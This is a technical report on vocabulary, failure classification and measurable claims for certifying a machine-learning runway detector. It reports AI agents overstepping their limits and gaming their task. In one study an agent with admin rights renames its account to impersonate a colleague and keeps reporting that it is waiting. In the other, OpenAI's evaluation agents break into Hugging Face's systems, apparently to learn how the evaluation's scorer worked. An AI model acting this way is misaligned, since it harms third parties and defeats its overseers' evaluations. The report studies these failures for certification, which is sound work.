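| Interference | Any light or signal from outside the aircraft that changes what the camera records, whoever or whatever sent it |
| Withdrawal | The detector stops giving a position and tells the crew |
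| Owner | The named person who has to answer for an entry |

The security team can keep writing about evasion and assets, and the safety team about hazards and malfunctions. Each must tell the other when it finds a new cause of wrong positions or changes a measure that the other relies on. For example, if the security team moves the stored runway coordinates to a different server, it must tell the safety team, whose coordinate check depends on them.

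This takes little work and keeps the terms that assessors in each field expect. However, information passes between the fields only when somebody realises that it should. If the security engineers think only of break-ins, they will send nothing about lamps, and the original gap will remain. The definition of interference makes this less likely but can't prevent it.

The number of term lists also grows quickly, because $n$ groups may need up to $n(n-1)/2$ lists, one for each pair. Two groups need one list. If the machine-learning developers, the airline and the airport also have their own vocabularies, there are five groups and up to ten lists. A shared vocabulary would need only five translations, one for each group.

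### The lamps in three files

The differences are clearest in what a team would write about the man with the lamps. In these three entries, the autopilot still steers by the detector.

With dependability as the umbrella, the entry might read: "This is an external hardware fault, human-made and malicious, that occurs during operation. A vulnerability in $\theta$ lets it cause an error in the network, which then fails without warning by returning false corners. These corners are an external fault for the position program. The aircraft could then fail catastrophically."

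A team that started from the loss would first record deaths or destruction of the aircraft. It would then identify a dangerous command that could lead to that loss, in this case the autopilot turning towards a runway that does not exist. The possible causes would be deceptive lights, fog, or a taxiway that the system had learned to treat as a runway. The team would then write a rule that the autopilot must not follow a position that contradicts the stored runway coordinates.

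With separate vocabularies, the security file would list an evasion attack by an outsider, and the safety file would list an undetected wrong position. The boundary entry would connect them: "Interference from ground lights can cause a wrong position on a clear evening. We assume that every attempt succeeds. Owner: the head of product security. The safety team relies on the coordinate check."

The umbrella entry gives the fullest account of what went wrong, and an investigator could compare it directly with an entry for fog. It also identifies the vulnerability that the supplier should repair. But it leaves out what the aircraft must do and the possibility that the man may come back with better lamps. Jonsson's version would add a difficulty, because he describes integrity in two ways. He first describes it as preventing unauthorised changes to the system's assets, and the lamps make no such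 changes. In his full model, integrity means keeping faults out, and on that reading it has failed.

The entry that starts from the loss is the only one that would have protected the aircraft if nobody had thought of lamps, because its rule applies to every cause, but it doesn't say who should patrol the field. The boundary entry is the easiest to act on because it has an owner and includes a warning to safety engineers not to treat the attack as a rare accident, but it exists only because a security engineer thought of the lamps.

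### Does an umbrella hide the opponent?

Security engineers object that an umbrella reduces an intelligent attacker to the word "malicious" in a list of fault classes. Once an attack is one more fault, it is tempting to give it a failure rate. Jonsson criticises an earlier index of security for something similar. It treated breaches as exponentially distributed in time, which he says is generally untrue. If $T$ is the time until a breach, this distribution implies

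$$P(T>t+s\mid T>t)=P(T>s)$$

so a man who has studied the detector for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than one who began this morning. This is a fair assumption for some electronic parts, but a poor one for somebody who learns.

The objection applies more to that kind of calculation than to the umbrella. *Towards a Stochastic Model for Integrated Security and Dependability Evaluation* (2006) keeps accidental and intentional failures in one model but treats the system's states as parts of a game. It uses the attacker's potential gains and losses to compute the attacker's expected behavior.

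A much simpler game shows how this changes the answer. Suppose a patrol of the field costs the airport 1 unit an evening and always finds the lamps, while a successful attack costs it 1,000. The attacker gains 10 if the lamps work and loses 40 if the patrol catches him. If the airport patrols with probability $q$, his expected gain from an attack is

$$10(1-q)-40q=10-50q$$

which falls to zero at $q=0.2$. If he attacks with probability $p$, an evening without a patrol costs the airport $1000p$ on average, which equals the cost of a patrol at $p=0.001$. At these two values, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour. The probability of an attack is now a result of the calculation. It falls if patrols become cheaper or a successful attack would cost the airport more, while a harsher penalty for the attacker only reduces how often the airport needs to patrol. A fixed failure rate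 would ignore what either side stands to gain or lose.

A team can therefore keep the umbrella term and still represent the attacker, provided it can estimate what the attacker wants. The numbers in this example are invented, and real estimates are hard to make because an attacker with a grievance, for instance, may not care about being caught. A team with no basis for such estimates should assume that someone will attempt an attack and record that the attacker will adapt.

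### Do glossaries and ontologies change anything?

Glossaries are often criticised because people can agree on a word and still disagree about whether a system passes. The EU-US list, for example, defines a test as a technical operation that determines a characteristic "according to a specified procedure", but it contains no procedures. People can also use the same word in different senses. The list's first edition defines validation as confirming that a product meets the requirements for its intended use, whereas the second edition's entry for "loss function" mentions a "validation set", which in machine learning means examples that developers hold back from training. If an engineer reports success on a validation set, someone could mistake this for confirmation that the product meets the requirements for its intended use.

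Probasco also concedes that even the best-defined taxonomy can't prevent disaster if people treat risk management as box-ticking. Definitions are still needed, because two teams can't agree on a test until they know what they are testing. Separating reliability from safety and security, as she recommends, shows that each needs its own test, though it doesn't supply one. A certification team can go further than the EU-US experts by keeping each entry open until it includes a test and the person who will run it.

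A more basic doubt about ontologies is whether engineers use them. Flammini and colleagues give no figures on use, but after describing several metamodels they still call for an ontology that is more widely accepted across fields. This suggests that no existing ontology had become standard by 2022. The lack of a standard would be a serious problem for a team that hoped to exchange its model with other companies or expected an assessor to know it already.

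Adoption by other companies matters less when an ontology is used within one project. A supplier can still benefit from a query that finds entries without owners. The team should begin with the few rules it wants to check and include only the concepts those rules need. If a spreadsheet can perform the same checks, the team should use one.

### Matching the structure to the project

The choice of structure depends mainly on how many groups have to share the vocabulary, how much of the design can still change, and how long the certification file has to last.

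| Situation | Structure that suits it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company writes the whole file and starts from nothing | Dependability as the umbrella | One definition for each word, and one account of every event |
| The system must also satisfy general rules on trustworthy AI | Linked diagrams | The team can see which duties its existing evidence covers and which, like fairness, need new work |
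| A failure could kill people and the design is still open | Starting from the loss | The analysis produces rules for the design before anyone has listed every cause |
| A product has many versions and engineers retrain it often | An ontology or metamodel | Software can repeat the checks after each change |
| Companies or governments must cooperate but neither can impose its terms | A negotiated glossary | Each side can see what it gave up and why |
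| Established teams must follow separate standards | Separate vocabularies with a boundary | The teams change few words, and each assessor sees familiar ones |

Most projects fit more than one row. The runway detector's applicant has established safety and security teams, and aviation documents already divide their work, so rewriting both files in one vocabulary would require a lot of translation for little benefit. Separate vocabularies with an agreed boundary are the sensible base. The 2004 taxonomy can supply the definitions of "fault", "error" and "failure" wherever these words cross the boundary and no regulator has defined them. Before the two teams divide the work, they should go through the losses together, because that is the best chance of finding an event that neither would think to send to the other. The boundary list can be a negotiated glossary with a column for tests.

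The five ways of misleading the detector are a check on this arrangement. Each should have one main entry and one owner, and any other part of the vocabulary that needs it should cross-reference that entry.

| Event | Main entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Safety file, under interference | Safety lead |
| Outline drawn wrongly by mistake | Training-data record, under wrong outlines | Training-data manager |
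| Outline drawn wrongly on purpose | The same entry | Training-data manager, who must inform the security lead |
| Deceptive lamps | Security file, under interference | Security lead |
| Repainted runway | Operating manual, under changes at airports | The airline's head of flight operations |

The two kinds of wrong outline share an entry because nobody can tell them apart from the image alone. If the applicant separated them by motive, a newly discovered wrong outline could not be filed until an investigator had established why someone drew it. The training-data manager can correct the outline immediately while the security lead checks for others like it. The repainted runway also needs an owner outside the supplier, because the airline receives the airport's announcements. The applicant should have the airline accept that responsibility in writing before the detector enters service.

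## Classifying the failures of a learned component

The owners in the last table can act only once somebody has decided what kind of event they are dealing with. After a bad landing, an investigator may have nothing more than a saved image, four wrong corners and the crew's account. Five questions, always asked in the same order, lead from that evidence to an entry in the certification file:

1. What service did the user expect? The answer names the system, its user and the conditions at the time.
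2. What state was wrong? It may be a value inside the running network, the stored parameters $\theta$, or data elsewhere, such as an old airport chart.
3. What do the investigators judge to be the cause? They trace it back at least as far as something the applicant or a supplier could have changed.
4. Was there an opponent, meaning someone who acted on purpose to bring the failure about?
5. Did the system or the world change in a way that makes the test evidence out of date?

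The expected service comes first because nobody can tell whether anything failed without knowing it. The question of whether an opponent was involved comes late because answering it early sends the event to one team before anyone has established what happened, which is how the lamps were lost between two files.

The classification must allow "unknown" as an answer, recorded with the name of the person who will investigate. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes a similar approach, in which annotators mark each classification as "known" or "potential". For the first 41 incidents, 51% of the annotations were marked "potential". Those annotators worked on incidents in a public database. A certification team should do better because it can inspect its own logs, but it will still have gaps.

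### Looking for the cause and the opponent

A checklist of common faults helps identify what caused a failure. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, built one from 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes on two programming websites and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. They found 375 faults specific to deep learning and sorted them into five groups: the structure of the network, the shape and format of its data, training (the largest group), the use of graphics processors, and calls to the software library. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) still uses this taxonomy to sort its faults.

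The online material and the interviews revealed different faults. Wrong labels in the training data appeared once in the online material and 12 times in the interviews, while a shortage of training data appeared only in the interviews, 14 times. Humbatova and colleagues explain that people can't usually solve training problems by posting a question or opening a bug report, so a supplier who searches only its bug tracker for the cause of a bad landing would probably miss the wrong outlines. The checklist also covers only faults that developers introduce, which excludes fog and lamps.

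*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard researchers, is the obvious starting point for asking whether an adversary caused a failure. It brings together 11 intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, and 6 unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Microsoft explained at the time that many papers had described how machine learning fails, but that inconsistent vocabulary had limited their usefulness.

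Their most useful column records whether the attacker breaks a traditional rule of access. In 7 of the 11 intentional failures, including poisoning and adversarial examples in the physical world, the attacker breaks no such rule. Asking whether anybody acted on purpose is therefore a better test for an opponent than asking whether anybody broke in, which would miss most of the list, including the lamps.

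Their first division, between intentional and unintentional failures, is harder to use in an investigation because investigators may never learn the motive behind a wrong outline. With five separate questions, investigators can record the service, the state and most of the cause, and mark the opponent as unknown.

### The detector's five troubles and an ordinary mistake

The table adds a sixth event to the five troubles, in which the network misreads one image for no visible reason, on a clear day and at an airport like those in the training images. The expected service is to give correct corners whenever conditions are within the ODD and to withdraw the answer otherwise.

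| Event | Service expected | Wrong state | Judged cause | Opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog thicker than the ODD allows | Withdrawal | Values computed from a washed-out image | Fog, an external fault, and the lack of a check that recognises it | No | No |
| Outline drawn wrongly by mistake | Correct corners | Values that favour the taxiway | The outline, which left a development fault in $\theta$ | No | No |
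| Outline drawn wrongly on purpose | Correct corners | The same | The same, with a malicious objective | Yes, during training | No |
| Deceptive lamps | Correct corners | Values that favour the rows of lights | The lamps, an external fault, and a vulnerability in $\theta$ | Yes, in use | No |
| Repainted runway | Correct corners | Values computed from markings the network never learned | Training images with the old markings, and an announcement that nobody read | No | Yes, in the world |
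| Ordinary misread image | Correct corners | Values that are wrong for no visible reason | A development fault in $\theta$, with no earlier cause found | No | No |

In all six rows, the wrong state is inside the running network. The column recording its location matters for failures where the wrong state is somewhere else. For example, retraining the network will not help if a technician loads last year's $\theta$ or the position program uses an old chart.

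The mistaken outline and the ordinary misread image differ only in how far back the investigators could trace the cause. The misreading may also come from a few bad outlines that nobody has found, so the entry should record how thoroughly the investigators searched for a cause.

### Is a known error rate a fault?

Suppose the network gives wrong corners for one test image in a thousand, and the applicant declares this error rate and the authority accepts it. When the network later misreads an ordinary image in service, the supplier might record the cause as "known error rate" and close the entry.

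The supplier has a reasonable argument, because everyone knew about the error rate and calling it a fault suggests that somebody should have repaired it, although some wrong answers are inherent in the method.

A failure rate is a count of failures over a set of images, so it cannot cause any of them. Each wrong answer has a cause in $\theta$ and will recur until someone changes $\theta$, which makes it a systematic failure in the sense that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* applies to software.

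The authority will tolerate such failures up to the accepted rate, but wrong corners within that rate are still incorrect service. A supplier that treats the rate as an explanation may also overlook a pattern in the failures. If one answer in a thousand is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over all airports, the position program can probably handle them. But the same average could come from one airport where the network fails on every approach.

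The entry should therefore record a development fault in $\theta$ as the cause. The team then groups misread images that seem to share an activation pattern and compares the total with the accepted rate. This classification makes every network faulty, as most large programs are, and "fault" in this sense carries no blame. The word doesn't separate good networks from bad ones, which differ in how often they fail and how much harm follows.

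### Is sensitivity to adversarial examples a vulnerability if no better model exists?

With any known way of building the runway network, some pattern of lights may still make it fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* notes an argument that a lack of robustness may be inherent in the way engineers now build models such as deep neural networks. If so, a supplier could say that the network has no vulnerability, only the ordinary limits of the technology, much as a camera that can't see through a wall is not defective.

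Siva Kumar and colleagues offer some support for this. They comment that in a perturbation attack, where somebody alters an input to get the desired answer, it "feels like the attacker is not misusing the system", because the altered image arrives just as a legitimate one would. Yet they class the attack as a breach of integrity, which they define as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. The attacker modifies the input, not the system, so the attack does not fit their definition.

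A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault cause harm, whether or not a remedy exists. Security engineers call a software flaw a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, even though the repair may take months. The comparison with the camera also fails, because the airline expects the detector to tell a runway from a field, while nobody expects a camera to see through walls.

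When no better model exists, the team can't close the entry by retraining the network, so it has to protect the system around the network, for example with the coordinate check. The network still has the vulnerability, but the landing system may not, provided the check catches every wrong position that matters. The entry therefore has to name the system it refers to. It should also have a review date, because a better model may appear after certification.

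Keeping the entry is better than deleting it, although it may stay open for the life of the aircraft and some security engineers will dislike that. If it were deleted, the safety team could remove the coordinate check to save money without knowing what the check was for.

### Is distribution shift a fault, a change or a gap in the specification?

It can be any of them, because the same shift can arise in several ways. Suppose the detector fails at dusk, and the images in service are darker than those in training.

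If the ODD allows dusk landings but the supplier collected only midday images, the cause is a development fault in the training data, and the supplier has to collect more images. If the ODD doesn't mention light at all, the fault is in the specification (car engineers would call this an insufficiency of specification), and whoever wrote the ODD has to rewrite it. If the training set included dusk but the airport has since replaced its yellow lights with white ones, the operating environment has changed, and someone, probably at the airline, has to notice the new lights.

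Siva Kumar and colleagues list distributional shift as an unintended failure. This classification is poor because a network may still process shifted images correctly. It is safer to record the shift as an observation and use the question about change to determine how it arose.

An event can also move from one class to another over time. On the morning after the repainting, the new markings count as a change. If the airline knows about them and still uses the detector there six months later, the investigators will judge the airline's decision to be the cause. The team should therefore set a deadline for dealing with each known change.

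### Sorting failures by what a monitor can detect

Dario and colleagues approach the problem from the input images. They start with the 2004 taxonomy's three groups of faults (development, physical and interaction) and find that most faults can't be mapped onto an image. For example, a wrong outline in the training set or a damaged chip doesn't change the image that the network later processes incorrectly. They therefore introduce the *data threat*, an input that could make the network fail. Only some faults show up as data threats.

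| Data threat | What it means | Where it tends to come from | What a monitor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | The image falls outside the ODD | Interaction faults | Operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position |
| Out-of-distribution threat | The image is inside the ODD but unlike the training data | Limits of development, such as gaps in the training set | Properties of the image, such as brightness |
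| In-distribution error | The image resembles the training data and the network still gets it wrong | Development or physical faults, or subtle interaction faults such as adversarial attacks | The network's internal values or its output |

A network's model scope is the set of images that it reads correctly. One kind of monitor checks for signs that an image lies outside this scope.

The experiment used a public collection of synthetic landing images. Of the 12,212 training images, 64% met the limits on position and angle in the study's own ODD, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network draws a box around the runway, and its answer counted as correct only if this box and the true one overlapped on at least 70% of the total area they covered together. By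 this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

They then added one monitor of each kind. The figures in the next table are percentages of the 2,212 images, except for the last column, which is a ratio calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Misread images rejected | Misread images let through | Correctly read images rejected | Share of rejected images that were misread |
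|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many misread images as the sum of what each catches alone. They also consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system. The last column suggests that the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were also barely better than rejecting images at random, in which case about 20% of the rejected images would have been misread. With all three monitors switched on, 17.7% of the answers that got through were still wrong.

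Knowing that an image is outside the ODD or the training distribution is therefore a poor way to predict a wrong answer, at least for this network and these simple monitors. Rejecting an image outside the ODD may still be right, since nobody has approved the detector for those conditions. But an investigator should not record "outside the training distribution" as the cause of a failure merely because a monitor flagged the image.

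The researchers also added artificial blur, noise, glare and fog to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the network misread 29.3% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor failed to catch mistakes on only 1.2% of all images, but only because it rejected about 95% of them. The network misread roughly a quarter of the images that the monitor accepted.

The study's ODD requires clear daylight and excludes fog, so a foggy image is an ODD violation. But the ODD monitor in the experiment received only the aircraft's position and attitude, so detecting fog was left to the out-of-distribution monitor. A certification file should classify fog by the text of the ODD and record separately which monitor can detect it. If the class depended on the monitor, adding a visibility sensor would change the class of every foggy landing.

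The two rows of lamps do not fit this scheme well, because it classes adversarial attacks as in-distribution errors and describes them as imperceptible to humans. The lamps are plainly visible and may not resemble anything in the training set. An attacker can choose an image of any of the three kinds, so the classification needs a separate question about whether an attacker was involved.

### Tracing errors through long tasks

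*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain from fault to error to failure to long tasks performed by agents built on language models. Such an agent may work on one task for hours, so an early error can propagate through many steps before anybody sees its effect. By contrast, a misread runway image leads to a wrong position within a fraction of a second.

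Their running example is an agent in a simulated software company that was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No adversary was involved, and the environment had not changed. The expected service was a running server, and the wrong state was the record that Alex had received the question. The investigators trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory.

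The study covers 95 failed runs, mostly of agent teams answering research questions, from two public collections. An annotator read the full record of each run and filled in 38 fields, including where the earliest relevant fault entered, whether anything contradicted it, and what happened next.

- The fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger collection.
- In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of these, no agent acted on it.
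- Somebody or something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agents made a new plan and kept the false belief behind the old one.
- Restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

The most useful result for a taxonomy is that the same symptom can have different causes. Each run was labelled from an existing list of failure modes. One label, incorrect verification, applied to 44 runs with five kinds of cause: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts, 6 garbled handovers, 4 misread observations and 2 defective instructions. The checker failed in all 44 runs, but a better checker would have had to examine something different in each group. A file that recorded only the label would omit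 the cause, as would one that recorded only "wrong corners".

No agent was to blame for some failures. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of a collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw text, so identifying them did not depend on anyone's judgement.

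The other results rely on annotations by a language model, and the researchers have no figure for agreement between human annotators. For 88 runs, they could compare the step the model marked as the failure's origin with the step humans had labelled as the decisive mistake. The two matched exactly in 45% of these runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. Some mismatch is expected because the two labels mean slightly different things, and in 37 runs the model's origin was earlier, as the definitions would suggest. Even so, the percentages are better treated as a first estimate. The sample also contained no attacks on outside systems and almost no actions that affected them.

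### One intrusion and two entries

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. This was a security incident for Hugging Face, which had to contain the unauthorised intrusion whoever or whatever was responsible. It was also a failure of behaviour for OpenAI, because its agents acted outside their intended task.

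The two descriptions are consistent with the chain in the 2004 taxonomy, where one system's failure is an external fault for another. The companies answer the five questions differently because each is asking about its own system. Hugging Face expected only authorised use and faced an opponent. OpenAI expected its agents to stay within the evaluation, and no outsider had attacked it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

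A certifier doesn't have to settle whether a program can act "on purpose". The victim's defences have to cope with an intruder that chooses its actions and tries another route when one fails, so the victim should treat it as an opponent. The developer has to investigate its own development faults to find out why the agents behaved as they did and why nothing contained them.

Microsoft's more recent taxonomy is less clear about such an event. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) distinguishes security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability "of the agentic AI system", from safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. In the intrusion, the loss occurred in somebody else's system, so a strict reader would call it a safety failure. That classification works for the developer's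 records but would confuse the victim's security team. Microsoft also uses "safety" much more broadly than this report does, since its example is a system that gives some users worse service than others.

The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. Such lists date quickly, so an entry that cites the taxonomy needs the version number. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of testing by the company's red team.

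Whether the event counts as an incident at all can also depend on the regulator's definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The OECD and the EU AI Act require actual harm, whereas the public AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. California's law on frontier models includes loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an intrusion that injured nobody would fall outside that clause. Sidhu and colleagues also find no settled rule for whether repeated occurrences of one failure are one incident or many. For the runway detector, a team could count every misread image, every affected landing or every underlying fault, and the three totals might differ by a factor of hundreds.

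### Do two assessors give the same answers?

A procedure is of little use to a certifier if two competent people follow it and disagree. Suppose two assessors separately classify 50 events as malicious or not.

| | Assessor B: malicious | Assessor B: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: malicious | 15 | 6 |
| Assessor A: not malicious | 4 | 25 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 events, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.80$. Some of this would occur by luck. A calls 21 events malicious (42%) and B calls 19 malicious (38%), so if they had chosen independently at those rates, their expected agreement would be

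$$p_e = 0.42\times 0.38 + 0.58\times 0.62 \approx 0.52$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.52}{1-0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value also depends on how common each answer is. If the assessors agreed on only 2 malicious events and 38 harmless ones, and disagreed on 10, with 5 in each direction, they would still agree on 80% of events, but kappa would fall to about 0.17. Attacks are likely to be rare in a real file, so an applicant who reports only the percentage could make weak agreement look good.

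Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual events. A found 21 malicious events and B found 19, but they disagreed about ten events. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) draws the same distinction for the reasoning failures of language models, where two raters can produce similar overall rates while disagreeing about which items carry the label. This might not matter to a statistician counting attacks per year, but it matters a great deal in certification, because each of the ten events could end up with two owners or none.

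Nobody appears to have published such a test for certifying a runway detector, but there are figures for related tasks. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), people sorted the failures of agents on research tasks, and in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they sorted agent failures by which component and which step caused them. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared a person with a language model, and *BenchTrace* (2026) compared two language models. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two people share divided by the number that either used. Krippendorff's alpha, also in the table, corrects for chance much as kappa does.

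| Study | What the annotators sorted | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* | An interpretive judgement about reasoning | Two people | Kappa 0.66 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 50 agent runs | Three experts | Kappa 0.85 in the fifth round |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Responsible component, and step of origin | Experts, first round | Alpha 0.72 and 0.64 |
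| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Names of failures, from two sources | A person and a language model | Kappa 0.72 and 0.81 |
| *BenchTrace* | Failure modes in six tasks | Two language models | Kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Tags for five security incidents | Three of its authors | Jaccard 0.65 to 0.78 |

These measures and tasks differ too much for the figures to be ranked. The experts reached 0.85 after five rounds of revising the categories until they agreed, so that figure shows what a small group can achieve after much discussion. Agreement might be lower for a new assessor who has only the written definitions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reports initial agreement of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of boundary cases and fine distinctions between types. *BenchTrace* also found lower agreement where the list of failure modes was more complex. The invented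 assessors' 0.58 on a plain yes-or-no question would be reasonable for a first attempt but poor as a final result.

Annotators' backgrounds also affect how well they agree. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the largest disagreements concerned harm, where two of the three annotators had much less experience than the third. Safety and security engineers will have the same trouble with the parts of the list that come from each other's field.

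Older taxonomies were often checked differently. Humbatova and colleagues asked another 21 developers whether they had encountered each of 15 categories of fault, and for 13 categories, at least half of the developers had. This is good evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't show that two developers would give the same fault the same name. On agreement, the researchers report that 111 of the 1,059 online items (about 10%) needed a group discussion, after a third evaluator had already settled some disagreements. Only 149 items concerned deep learning at all, so many of the agreements may have been easy.

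At least one of two evaluators tagged 297 passages from the interviews. They gave matching tags to 95 passages, about a third, and conflicting tags to only 6. In the other 196 cases, one evaluator tagged the passage and the other did not. Their disagreements were therefore mostly about whether a passage described a problem, rather than what to call it. In certification, this corresponds to the question about the expected service, which suggests that a team should test agreement on that question before considering the finer classes of fault.

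A team can run such a test in a few days. One safety engineer and one security engineer independently sort the same 50 events, and the team calculates kappa for each question. The events should include awkward ones, such as the lamps and the dusk landing, because it is easy to agree about a broken wire. The team then rewrites the definitions that caused disagreement and repeats the test on new events, because the engineers will remember their earlier decisions. The events they disagreed about can go into the file as worked examples for the next assessor.

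## Turning the terms into claims that can be measured

Two assessors can share a definition of "failure" and still disagree about whether a system is good enough, because they need different measurements. Suppose the safety and security engineers both count a landing as failed when the camera system shows the pilot a wrong position without a warning. The safety engineers will want to know how often this happens on average over the landings the airline expects to fly. The security engineers will want to know whether somebody can make it happen, and an average is little help because the attacker chooses the landing. Anyone concerned with resilience will want to know how far performance drops after a change and for how long, which requires a curve of performance over time.

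*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) describes a way to make dependability attributes measurable. For each attribute, the method defines an *assurance property* (a statement or quantity that belongs to the attribute) and then an *assurance measure*, which expresses the property as a probability. In the paper's example, an unmanned aircraft taxies by itself, using a network that estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. For reliability, the property is that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the line, and the measure is the probability that it does. A separate measure for the network is the distribution of the differences between its estimates and the true distance.

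The same steps give three different measures for the runway detector:

| Attribute | Property | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The pilot sees no wrong position without a warning | Probability of failure per landing, averaged over the expected landings |
| Security | An outsider cannot cause such a failure | Probability that an attacker succeeds with a given effort |
| Resilience | The detector still finds the runway often enough after a change | Detection rate, hour by hour |

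All the figures for the runway detector in the calculations that follow are invented.

### Chance failures over 3,000 landings

The applicant has redesigned the detector as a display, so the pilot flies by other means and can compare the two positions. Suppose the airline makes 3,000 trial landings and the detector never fails. If every landing has the same probability of failure $p$, and the landings are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The engineers find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

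$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.001$$

If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, assessors can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability per trial is below about 0.001. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials.

Stricter limits quickly become impractical to test, since a bound of one in a million would take 3 million landings without a failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) cites aviation guidance that allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours. A trial of 3,000 landings is therefore roughly the right size for testing failures with minor effects, but far too small for failures that could destroy an aircraft.

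The bound also depends on the landings being independent and typical of future use. If the airline made all 3,000 at one airport during a dry summer, it mostly repeated the same test. The result would be poor evidence about landings at a different airport in a wet November, even if the ODD covers both sets of conditions.

### From a single image to a whole landing

Engineers usually test a network on single images, whereas an authority limits failures per flight or per landing. Pai works from the authority's limit down to the images. The example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows a probability of $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation that the system misses a sign. The system examines 12 images and reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6, so it misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network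 misses each image independently with probability $p_{\text{miss}}$, then

$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p_{\text{miss}}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\text{miss}})^{12-i}$$

Pai finds that $p_{\text{miss}}$ can be as high as 0.124 and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the formula gives about $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the allowance. On these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough.

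Pai also calculates that the engineers need 26,393 independent test images to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012. Halving that tolerance would quadruple the number of images.

The weak assumption is that the network misses each image independently, because successive images from one aircraft look alike. If all 12 were identical, the network would miss either all of them or none, and the system would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. Even if only 1% of signs stand in light that makes the network miss them in every image, the system misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the allowance. The network's average miss rate per image would still be 10% if it missed about 9% of the images of all other signs.

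Pai concedes that the images are correlated, and defends the formula as a way to set requirements but not to check them. Engineers still have to test the finished system on real sequences. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a network can meet the requirement of 0.1 while the system misses its target. The system therefore has to be judged by the test on whole sequences, which by the rule of three requires about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no misses.

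Pai's other assumptions matter just as much for the runway detector. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a sign, and the same assumption about runways would remove the lamps from the calculation. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic. As a next step, Pai suggests dividing the network's failure probability into one part for abnormal inputs and another for ordinary inputs the network has not seen before. This could work for fog, since weather records show how often it occurs, but for the lamps the engineers would need to know how often people attack.

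### How much attacks add

Let $a$ be the share of landings that somebody attacks and $s$ the probability that an attack succeeds. The overall probability of failure per landing is then

$$(1-a)\,p + a\,s$$

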